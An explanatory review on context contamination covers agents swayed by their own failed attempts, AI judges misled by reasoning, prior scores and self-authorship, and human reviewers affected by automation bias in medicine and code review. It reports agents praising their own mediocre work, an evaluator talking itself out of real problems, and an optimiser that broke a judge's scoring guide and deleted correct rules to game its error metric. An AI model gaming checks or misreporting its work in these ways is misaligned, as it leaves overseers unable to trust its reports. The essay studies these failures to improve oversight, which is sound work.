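A summary can also lose instructions. *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that side constraints, such as a rule the user set early on, survived compaction only about 17% of the time. But in the paper's own tests of newer models, which used sessions of more than 100 turns and summaries that the models wrote themselves, six of the seven models followed the user's standing rules in over 99% of their replies.

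### Choosing what to delete

An agent that deletes selectively has to decide which parts of its record are bad, possibly while those parts are influencing it. In AC3, the analyser normally can't see the first model's replies when it works out what the user wants, but the researchers also tested it with those replies visible. The table shows GPT-5-mini's scores when AC3 added the analysis without deleting anything.

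| | Mathematics | Programming | Databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No analysis** | 60% | 16% | 4% |
| **Analyser reads only the user's messages** | 80% | 53% | 32% |
| **Analyser also reads the model's replies** | 40% | 11% | 8% |

Once the analyser had read the replies, it helped little on database problems and made results worse on the other two types. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large. Telling the analyser to rely only on what the user had said did not make up the loss. An agent that needs to erase a result because it can't ignore it may therefore be a poor judge of what to erase. AC3 avoids part of this problem because it sets in advance what the analyser may read, so nobody has to spot the mistake.

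AC3 is not very good at telling helpful passages from harmful ones. To find out which passages were harmful, the researchers took 111 passages from 30 conversations and ran the last turn many times with and without each one. Most passages made little difference, and a small number did most of the harm. AC3's resets removed every harmful passage that the researchers could check, but they also removed nearly everything else, including all the helpful ones. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* therefore attributes the gain to rebuilding the task from the user's messages, not to careful selection.

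Some recent models can tidy their own context fairly well. Busch and colleagues gave seven models tools for replacing parts of their history with notes, along with one paragraph of advice, and compared them with the same models without the tools. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol cut the cost of a session by 16 to 58%. Their scores fell by a few percent on the easier sessions and rose on the harder ones. Claude Fable 5.1 lost 11% of its score on the harder sessions, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Wonder never used the tool for summarising history.

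However, these models mostly deleted material from tasks they had finished. Recognising that a task is over is easier than recognising that one's approach is mistaken. Busch and colleagues didn't test whether the models would delete their own errors. They also ran only three sessions of each kind, so small differences in score may be due to chance.

Resets may become less necessary as models improve. An engineer at Anthropic who built a system for long programming jobs found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too early when it thought it was running out of context. Compaction didn't fix this, so the system had to start a new agent with an empty context and a written handover. Claude Opus 4.5 largely didn't have this problem, and the engineer dropped the resets. But this is one engineer's experience with stopping early, and a model that no longer does that may still be influenced by its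 earlier mistakes.

A program that doesn't know whether the record will help or hurt can also retry a failed task once with it and once without, then keep whichever result passes the tests. If the tests are reliable, its chance of success is at least as high as with the better retry alone, for about twice the computation. But many tasks have no such tests, so a reviewer has to compare the two results. A reviewer that reads the failed attempt first may be drawn towards the same mistake.

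## AI judges influenced by what they read

An AI judge is a language model that assesses a model's output, possibly its own. People call it a monitor when it watches a system at work. A separate judge seems to solve the problem of an agent that can't ignore its own failed attempts, because the judge starts with an empty context and hasn't seen them.

An engineer at Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, so the engineer tried using a separate evaluator. The evaluator was still lenient, but it was much easier to make sceptical than the agent that had done the work. In early runs it found real problems, but its own reasoning then led it to dismiss them and approve the work. The engineer had to rewrite its instructions several times before its grades seemed reasonable.

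A judge also has to read the work it assesses, which puts that work into its context. AC3's analyser gave worse advice once it could read the replies it was checking. Some influence is desirable, because a judge should respond to the quality of the work. Influence becomes contamination when, for example, the judge approves a wrong answer because the explanation sounds good.

### Answers with the reasoning attached

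Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested whether AI judges do better when they can read a model's reasoning as well as its answer. Qwen3-8B answered 500 short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and got 23.2% right. Each judge saw the answers both with and without the reasoning, and approved an answer by saying it was certain that the answer was correct. The table gives percentages of all 500 answers.

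| Judge | Approved, answer only | Approved, with reasoning | Agreed with the truth, answer only | Agreed with the truth, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8 | 88.0 | 58.2 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0 | 41.2 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8 | 35.4 | 63.4 | 76.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 | 18.8 | 75.8 | 84.0 |

Qwen3-8B approved half of the wrong answers when it saw them alone, and 86% when it also saw the reasoning. If it had been able to disregard the reasoning, seeing it would not have led the model to approve more wrong answers.

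For stronger judges, the reasoning could be useful evidence. In one case, Qwen3-8B answered that Toyota first came to the United States in 1958, but its reasoning included the possibility that some sources might give 1957, the reference answer. Claude approved 29% of wrong answers without seeing the reasoning and 8% when it could see it.

However, the share of right answers that Claude rejected also rose, from 9% to 44%. This had little effect on its overall agreement with the truth because most answers were wrong. A judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the truth 76.8% of the time. If half the answers had been right and Claude had made errors at the same rates, reading the reasoning would have lowered its agreement from about 81% to 74%. By the same calculation, DeepSeek's agreement would still have risen, from 73% to 76%.

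Better-written reasoning misled even the strong judges. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 46.4% of the questions correctly. Claude approved 12% of its wrong answers when it didn't see the reasoning and 63% when it did, and Claude's agreement with the truth fell from 90.0% to 55.8%. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 88.0% to 51.6%. Tu and colleagues think DeepSeek's reasoning looked plausible and well organised even when it was wrong.

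To find out what the judges were responding to, the researchers altered the reasoning without changing the answers. They first disrupted its fluency by inserting four true but irrelevant statements, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. They then made the inserted statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100, to see whether factual errors had a further effect. This test used a sample in which 44.8% of the answers were right.

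Inserting true statements at the start of the reasoning cut Qwen3-8B's approvals from 91.0% to 61.0%, GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek's from 24.4% to 1.0%. False statements cut Qwen3-8B's approvals further, to 47.6%, but GPT-4o approved slightly more answers with false statements than with true ones. The same insertions usually had less effect at the end of the reasoning. Rejecting 99% of answers when nearly half are right is a large overreaction, even though it is reasonable to be wary of a model that wanders off the subject.

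All these judges had to give a verdict immediately, without any reasoning of their own. Judges that can think first might be harder to sway.

### The same patch in a different turn

A judge's verdict can also depend on where the work appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote patches, or changes to a program's code, for real software problems. The models then rated how likely each patch was to be correct, and the projects' own tests showed which patches worked. In the baseline condition, the patch was in the user's message in a new conversation. In the other two, it was in the model's own previous turn, or the model wrote and rated it in a single reply. Models tended to rate their patches more favourably when the patches appeared in their own turns than in a new conversation.

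If every rating rose by the same amount, a developer could simply raise the pass mark. Khullar and colleagues therefore also measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{works}} > r_{\text{fails}}) + \tfrac12 P(r_{\text{works}} = r_{\text{fails}}).$$

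A judge that rates patches at random scores 0.5, and one that always rates working patches higher than failing ones scores 1. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, it scored 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. Its scores fell because its ratings of failing patches rose more than its ratings of working ones.

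Telling a model that it had written a patch did not produce this effect. In a related test, models rated the security risk of patches in a new conversation. Their average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no one as the author. In the same kind of task, giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce its leniency towards its own patches.

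The position of the patch in the conversation doesn't fully explain the effect either. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, it scored 0.99 even when they appeared in its own turns. The effect was strongest when a model had actually written the work. One possible explanation is that people who submit a patch usually believe it works, so a model continuing the conversation in that role may predict a favourable rating. Whatever the cause, a developer who tests a judge only on other models' work could overestimate how well it will check its own.

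Khullar and colleagues point out that moving the work into a new context easily avoids this problem. But the judge still reads the work, and in Tu and colleagues' experiment, reading it seems to have mattered more than authorship. On a different sample of questions, Qwen3-8B approved 61.4% of its own answers immediately after giving them. As a separate judge, it approved 61.7% when it could read the reasoning and 53.7% when it couldn't.

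### Scores and labels from earlier reviews

A new context may also contain someone else's verdict, because programs that send work back for revision often keep the previous score and show it to the next judge. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 20 texts to score from 0 to 5. In one condition, they added a note telling the models that the text was a revision and giving a previous score, which they had chosen at random from below the pass mark of 4.

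Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average when they saw the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's hardly changed. The judges weren't told that the earlier scores were random, and a real low score would be some evidence of a weak text. But on one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's score fell from 5 to about 4 whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. If GPT-4.1 had been treating the earlier score as evidence, the 1.0 should have lowered its score more than the 3.9 did.

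Warning a judge to disregard earlier verdicts has had mixed results. A note giving an earlier verdict lowered the score GPT-4.1 gave one summary by 0.43 points without a warning and by 0.46 with one. Asking the model to analyse the summary step by step increased the drop to 0.63. The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 classified 219 messages by whether they followed a campaign's rules. A wrong label in its context lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%, but with the warning its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the label was there.

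The researchers chose a wrong label for every message in that experiment, so the results don't show whether a judge should normally ignore labels. In ordinary use, the labels would come from an existing classifier, which was right on 49.7% of the full set of 441 messages. GPT-4.1 on its own was right on about 49% of them, so the classifier's label would be about as reliable as the judge's own opinion.

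Labels can influence a judge's explanation as well as its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) had judges compare a summary by a language model with one by an older kind of program. The summaries stayed the same, but the judges saw them with true labels, swapped labels or badges that carried no information. These changes shifted both the judges' preferences and the reasons they gave, so someone reading a judge's explanation may not be able to tell that a label influenced it.

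Tapwal and colleagues reduced the problem by making the judge first write notes on each summary, with quotations from the source. The program then locked the notes, and the judge had to score the summaries using only those notes. This stops a judge from rewriting its evidence to fit its preference, but a label may still affect which evidence it writes down.

### Right answers with bad reasoning

A correct final answer can make a judge overlook mistakes in the reasoning that led to it. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a set of mathematics problems with flawed solutions that still end in the original answer. They made the flaws in four ways:

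- removing a fact from the problem that the solution needs
- shuffling the steps
- deleting an essential step
- replacing the argument with a circular one.

Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, after reading instructions and examples on how to grade such flaws. A 3 meant the solution had no flaws. Each model could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, but o1 gave less than full marks to only 25.2% of the flawed solutions and GPT-5 to 51.6%. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 83.4%. When the answer was wrong as well as the reasoning, every model caught at least 97.4% of the bad solutions.

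A group of 195 people caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions they graded and solved 80.8% of the problems they tried. Their problems all came from the easier of the two main sources, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the models' scores. People also did little better than chance when a step was missing.

Some of the models' mistakes are debatable. In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. In the flawed solution, the student appeals to an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that there must be 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks, and Sun and colleagues say the model credited the student with an equation the student never wrote. But the student did write that 20 is the number that, added to its double, makes 60, so the model's reading is not absurd.

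*LogicGraph* (2026) describes a proof that reaches its conclusion without citing the rule it needs. A formal verifier, a program that checks whether each step follows from the ones cited, rejected the proof. The AI judges accepted it, apparently because they supplied the missing rule. Accepting such a proof does no harm if the user only wants to know whether the conclusion is true, but it is a serious error if the judge is supposed to check the proof.

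Sun and colleagues tested in four open-weight models whether the correct answer caused the misjudgments. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and replaced its internal representation of the correct answer with that of an answer one higher. The solution's written reasoning stayed the same, but the verdict changed in 52% to 86% of cases. A wrong answer is a good reason to reject a solution, so a changed verdict doesn't prove that the model had noticed the flaw. But the models' explanations also pointed out flaws in the reasoning much more often.

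They also trained a probe to estimate, from a model's internal numbers, the probability that the model was treating a solution as valid. When GPT-OSS-20B wrongly accepted a solution, the estimate started near 50% and rose above 80% by the end of its reasoning. This resembles how Anthropic's evaluator talked itself into approval. But the probe was trained only on cases where the model's verdict was correct, so near the end it may have been detecting the coming verdict rather than a belief about the solution.

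### Solving the problem first

One remedy is to make the judge solve the problem before it assesses an answer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this with school mathematics problems. When Qwen3-4B read an answer and judged it, it approved 65% of the wrong ones. When it first solved the problem without seeing the answer, and approved only answers that matched its own, it approved 1.2% of the wrong ones and 97% of the right ones.

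A judge can see another model's answer and still judge it well if it commits to its own answer first. Zhou showed this on 128 problems, using answers from a model trained to produce whatever the judge approved, which made the wrong answers unusually convincing. When Qwen3-4B was told to work out the answer independently and reject if unsure, it still approved 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it approved 1.2%, even though the other model's answer was in its context throughout.

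There is a simple limit on how often an independent judge can approve a wrong answer. Let $a$ be the judge's own accuracy on the problems that the other model got wrong. If it works independently and approves only exact matches, it can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so

$$P(\text{approve} \mid \text{wrong}) \le 1-a.$$

Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of these problems, so it would approve at most about 7% of wrong answers if it judged independently. A judge that approves 71.9% of wrong answers can't be working independently, even if it is instructed to.

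This method works only if the judge can solve the problem and the answer is short enough to match. Zhou also tried it on programming problems, where each judge assessed 16 candidate programs per problem. Writing a solution first made a judge with 8 billion weights less likely to overrate the programs it picked, but it made a judge with 1.7 billion weights slightly worse because most of its solutions were wrong. A judge that relies on its own solution also cannot learn from someone else's, which is a loss when checking a solution is easier than finding one.

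Solving the problem first can also make a judge worse at checking reasoning. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, models often worked out the answer themselves, saw that it matched the solution's answer, and then missed flaws in the solution's reasoning. Zhou's method is therefore suited to checking answers, not the reasoning behind them.

### Hiding the reasoning

Another remedy is to show the judge only the answer. This would have helped Qwen3-8B in Tu and colleagues' main test, where its verdicts were correct 58.2% of the time without the reasoning and 33.2% with it. It would also have helped Claude judge DeepSeek's answers. But hiding Qwen3-8B's reasoning from Claude would have removed useful clues, and Claude would have accepted more wrong answers. Whether to hide the reasoning therefore depends on both the judge and the model it is judging.

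If the judge's job is to assess the reasoning, a developer could hide the final answer instead. Sun and colleagues' results suggest this might help, but a judge that can solve the problem may soon work out the answer and be influenced by it anyway.

### Checks outside the text

A judge can't answer some questions from the text alone. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an agent made repeated changes in a task where success depended on how simulated users responded. The agent called all 54 of its changes improvements, but 56% had no effect or made things worse. A strong judge read the complete work, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts. Of the changes it accepted, 44% had made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

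This was a small pilot, and the judge's errors may not have come from contamination. The judge never saw the users' responses, so it would have had to guess even if it could disregard every misleading sentence. In a second task, where success or failure was visible in the work itself, the same judge stopped accepting false improvements.

An outside check can be useful even if it returns very little information. When the agent learned only whether the simulated users' responses had led to acceptance or rejection, its average result was 110.0, compared with 113.0 when it also saw the measurements. Anthropic's engineer gave the evaluator a different kind of outside check by letting it click through the running application, which revealed bugs that were hard to see in the code. The evaluator still missed some bugs in features it hadn't tried thoroughly.

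Automatic checks can fail too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that rewrote an AI judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to a set of reference scores. The program once replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving ratings, so the surrounding software filled in a 3 out of 5 for every quality. Because the 3s happened to be closer to the average reference score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program kept the broken instructions.

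Wahi now treats the judge as an adviser. If automatic checks reject a change, the judge's approval can't override them. The judge is still useful for questions that no simple rule can settle, such as whether a new instruction will apply beyond the cases that prompted it. In six rounds of rewriting the code judge's instructions, the only reliable improvement came from constraining the order in which it wrote its output.

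An outside check also depends on the standard it uses. In Wahi's work on contracts, one wrong reference label led the program to delete correct compliance rules so that its results would match the label. For the ratings of code, senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 sets of files. A language model, adjusted to match the engineers' scores, scored the other 39, so most of the reference scores came from an AI judge.

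## Human reviewers influenced by AI output

Organisations that don't trust an AI's output, or an AI judge's verdict on it, usually ask a person to check. A doctor or programmer can draw on knowledge that didn't come from the AI. But reviewers often see the AI's answer before they form their own view, and people find it hard to set aside what they have just read. Researchers call the tendency to favour a machine's suggestions automation bias.

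### Wrong suggestions on medical images

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they thought was an AI system. The system suggested a rating for each mammogram on a standard scale of suspicion. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows the percentage of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

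| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderate | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| High | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the experiment had no comparison with radiologists working without AI. If the 12 mammograms were harder than the rest, some of the gap would have appeared without any suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the figures can't be applied directly to real products.

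In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI.

The readers sometimes rejected the AI's marks, though. The AI wrongly marked 14 mammograms of healthy women, and the readers correctly cleared 39% of these with the AI, up from 21% without it. On one such mammogram, shown in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked a false finding when they worked alone, but only two did so when they saw three AI marks. Perhaps the readers looked mainly at the marked places and could see that they were harmless.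 Or they may have become less willing to recall anyone by the second reading, which would also explain some of the missed cancers. Nobody read the mammograms twice without AI, so the experiment can't rule this out.

A smaller study of brain scans, with only nine readers, also found that AI influenced more experienced readers less. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, readers assessed scans on which an AI falsely reported aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

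People trained to use AI critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors whose recommendations had no planted errors scored 84.9%, while those whose recommendations had serious errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. If the whole difference came from those three cases, the errors lowered scores on them by about 23 points. The trial had no group without AI, so this difference combines the harm from bad advice with the missed benefit of good advice.

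### Why reviewers follow wrong advice

Suppose a radiologist changes her answer to match an AI's, and the AI turns out to be wrong. If she knew the AI was usually more accurate than she was, her reliance was reasonable and she was unlucky. If she accepted its answer because checking was too much trouble, she over-relied on it. A third possibility is that the AI's output contaminated her judgment. She may have looked carefully and meant to judge for herself, but the AI's mark made a harmless shadow look like a tumour.

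To learn anything about reliance, researchers need to know what the reviewer would have said without the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when someone's first answer already agrees with the AI's, their final answer can't show whether they relied on it. When the two differ and the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves towards the AI's answer:

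$$w=\frac{\text{final answer}-\text{first answer}}{\text{advice}-\text{first answer}}.$$

A pathologist who estimates 20%, sees an AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% gives the AI's estimate a weight $w$ of 0.5. She should do this if she thinks the two estimates are independent and equally good, so a substantial weight is not by itself evidence of bias.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In the final answers, the expert's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. When the experts had ten seconds per image, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Inaccurate AI estimates still influenced the experts' answers, though less strongly.

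Rosbach's team also checked whether estimates fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of 560 cases, an expert moved from the right side to the wrong side when the AI was also on the wrong side. The AI helped an expert move to the right side in 29 cases. The experts' average error still fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it, because small improvements in many estimates outweighed some bad changes near the threshold.

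As in the mammography study, nobody repeated the task without AI. Even without AI advice, an expert's second estimate would differ from the first, and it would tend to resemble the AI's because both attempt to measure the same thing. The advice may therefore not have caused some of the 38 harmful changes or some of the weight on the AI's estimates.

A better experiment would randomly assign some reviewers to repeat the task unaided. To separate the three explanations, it would also have to vary what reviewers know and how hard they try. If people follow an AI less after learning that it is often wrong, at least part of their reliance was a response to its apparent quality. If they follow wrong advice less when they have more time or better pay, lack of effort was part of the problem. To detect contamination, researchers could show people an AI's answer, reveal that they had picked it at random,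 and pay them to judge the case independently. If their judgments still differed from those of people who never saw the answer, the difference would be contamination. The medical experiments were designed to study how doctors use AI advice, so they didn't include this test.

Asking reviewers for their reasons is easier but less reliable. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their readings of mammograms. Some said they had missed a finding that the AI pointed out, others said they trusted the AI more than themselves, and others gave a different or unclear reason. When only their confidence had changed, they mostly said they trusted the AI. But a contaminated reviewer might sincerely say that she had looked again and seen a tumour.

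The best evidence of contamination comes from outside medicine. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, in which participants wrote about public issues with an AI that suggested how to continue their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and the participants' own attitudes moved towards it. Most didn't notice the bias or its influence. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect. The suggestions had less influence when people only read them as plain text, so part of the effect came from people working them into their own writing. The participants were not reviewing anything and were not paid to return to their earlier opinions, but the result suggests that knowing about an influence is not enough to remove it.

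### Looking where the AI points

AI advice also affects where reviewers look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience reviewed short programs that contained planted defects. Some reviews started from nothing, some from a review by GPT-4, and some from a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted defect. On average, the developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised. Developers given a review mostly commented on the places it mentioned, while those without one commented on a much wider range of places.

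Starting from GPT-4's review helped developers find more minor problems but no more serious ones. It didn't save time either, because they had to check each comment against the code. Keeping a valid comment is reasonable, so the 89% figure doesn't show automation bias. The narrower search is more worrying, because a developer can reject every bad comment and still miss a defect that isn't in the review.

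The same change in attention can be useful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and their overall accuracy at detecting cancer improved. The study involved 12 radiologists and 150 women, half of whom had cancer, according to the Radiological Society of North America. A reader who concentrates on the marked areas will do well when the AI has marked the tumour and badly when it hasn't. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers' eyes paused slightly less often on cancers the AI had missed, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47 without AI.

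This is a particular risk when the AI gives advice on only some cases or some parts of a case. The mammography system in that study marked a region only if its suspicion score was at least 10 out of 100, so readers could take the absence of a mark as reassurance, even though the system gave no explicit indication that the area was healthy.

### Labels that match the suggestions

People who label data for research or for training AI often start from a model's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of such suggestions on 410 online workers, who marked the themes in quotations from community discussions. Some saw only the quotation, while others also saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama. The suggestions changed which labels people chose and made them more confident, but didn't make them faster.

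The experiment showed that a model scores higher when researchers test it against labels from people who saw its suggestions. Suppose a model agrees with independent workers on 60 of 100 quotations. If seeing its suggestions leads the workers to agree on 20 more, the model will appear to be 80% accurate without having improved. The experiment couldn't measure how accurate people were when the model was right or wrong, because many of the quotations had more than one reasonable set of labels. It also didn't compare experts with beginners.

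A simple precaution is to hide the model's suggestions until people have chosen their own labels. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual labelling project, did this and still found the model useful because it caught examples that people had missed. One was an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which belonged under "vegetarian".

### Judging first

A reviewer who records a judgment before seeing the AI's answer can return to that judgment later, but the AI's answer may influence whether they do. The first judgment can also anchor the reviewer, making them too reluctant to accept good advice.

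In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases. One group saw an analysis by a specially instructed version of GPT-4 before answering. The other group answered with ordinary resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise. The second group scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% afterwards, while the first group scored 85%. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores wasn't statistically significant, but the first group did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was significant.

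Judging first did not improve accuracy in this trial and may have made doctors hold on to weaker answers. But the AI alone averaged 87%, so a first judgment had few chances to protect anyone from bad advice. Revisions raised scores for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

The doctors' answers also seem to have influenced the AI. It was supposed to analyse each case independently, but in the second group the doctor's answer was already in its context. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. A doctor might take this agreement as confirmation when the AI was partly repeating her own answer. Running the AI in a separate session without the doctor's answer would avoid this.

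Other evidence also suggests that people hold on to their first answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which someone's first answer differed from the AI's. People who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch, even after allowing for whether each answer was right. However, only 27 people took part, and feeling sure of an answer can be a reasonable basis for trusting it.

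Experience may make reviewers more resistant to AI advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Experience therefore protects people from bad advice but can also make them harder to correct.

### Fixed orders and warnings

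Forensic scientists have developed a stricter version of judging first. A DNA analyst who knows the suspect's profile may see a match in an ambiguous sample from a crime scene. The letter *Sequential Unmasking* proposed that a case manager decide what to test and that the analyst interpret the results without irrelevant information about the case. In linear sequential unmasking, a later version, the analyst examines and documents the crime-scene evidence before seeing the suspect's sample.

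*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extended the idea to expert decisions in general. It proposes ordering information by how objective and relevant it is and how strongly it could bias the expert. By this standard an AI's verdict should usually come late, because it is relevant but could strongly influence everything the expert examines afterwards. CSAFE, an American centre for forensic statistics, offers a worksheet that records how an analyst's opinion changed, so that someone else, such as a defence lawyer, can see which piece of information caused the change. The paper's argument rests on research showing that order affects decisions, not on a trial showing that the full procedure makes experts more accurate.

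Warnings and labels are easier to add but have had mixed results. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms that another radiologist or an AI had already marked. Telling them who or what had made the marks raised their rate of corrections from 13.6% to 19.1%. They also overturned the AI's errors more readily than another radiologist's. They may have been more suspicious of the AI, but many of its errors were false alarms about harmless calcium deposits, which may have been easier to dismiss. In the labelling experiment, saying that the suggestions came from AI made no notable difference to how helpful people found them.

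Telling reviewers which advice to doubt seems to work better than a general warning. In a trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a traffic-light signal and an accuracy rating for each ChatGPT recommendation, based on three other AI models' opinions. Half the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Doctors who saw these signals, along with ChatGPT's general accuracy, scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. The signals gave doctors new evidence about which recommendations were wrong, so the trial doesn't show that doctors became better at ignoring advice. Other models may also catch deliberate errors more easily than natural ones, which several models might share.

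### The cost of hiding good advice

Reviewers often underuse AI. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors diagnosed cases with or without access to a language model. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode correct AI advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. They would have done better on average by always following the AI.

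Less experienced reviewers may lose the most if they can't see the AI's advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, an AI's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Much of this benefit disappeared when the suggestions were biased.

Whether showing the advice helps depends on how often it is right. Suppose a reviewer working alone gets 80% of yes-or-no cases right. After seeing the AI's answer, she gets 95% right when the AI is right and 40% right when it is wrong. If the AI is right with probability $a$, her accuracy is

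$$0.95a+0.40(1-a),$$

which exceeds 80% when $a$ is above about 73%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, she will be right 89.5% of the time, so hiding its answers would cost her 9.5 points. In an experiment where 30% of the advice was wrong, as in the later mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' study, she would score 78.5%, slightly worse than without AI. A study with many planted errors can therefore make an AI look harmful even if it would help in ordinary use.

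Someone else may be relying on the reviewer to catch the AI's mistakes, so the average isn't all that matters. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 cases with the AI that is right 90% of the time, assuming that a reviewer working alone is equally accurate whether the AI is right or wrong.

| | Reviewer judges alone | Reviewer sees AI's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 855 |
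| Only the AI right | 180 | 45 |
| Only the reviewer right | 80 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 60 |

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first makes fewer errors, but she also accepts three times as many of the AI's errors. An organisation can catch more of these errors by having the reviewer and the AI judge each case separately and sending disagreements to someone else. Breast screening programmes often do this with two radiologists.

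But independent judgments produce 260 disagreements instead of 85, so the third person has 175 more decisions to make. If the third person settles 80% of disagreements correctly, the final answer will be right in 928 cases with independent judgments and 923 when the reviewer sees the AI's answer first, a difference of only five. If the third person is right 95% of the time, the figures are 967 and about 936. If the third person is right less than about 77% of the time, showing the reviewer the AI's answer first will produce more right answers. Independence will also help less if the reviewer and the AI tend to find the same cases hard, since they will then make more of the same mistakes even without influencing each other.
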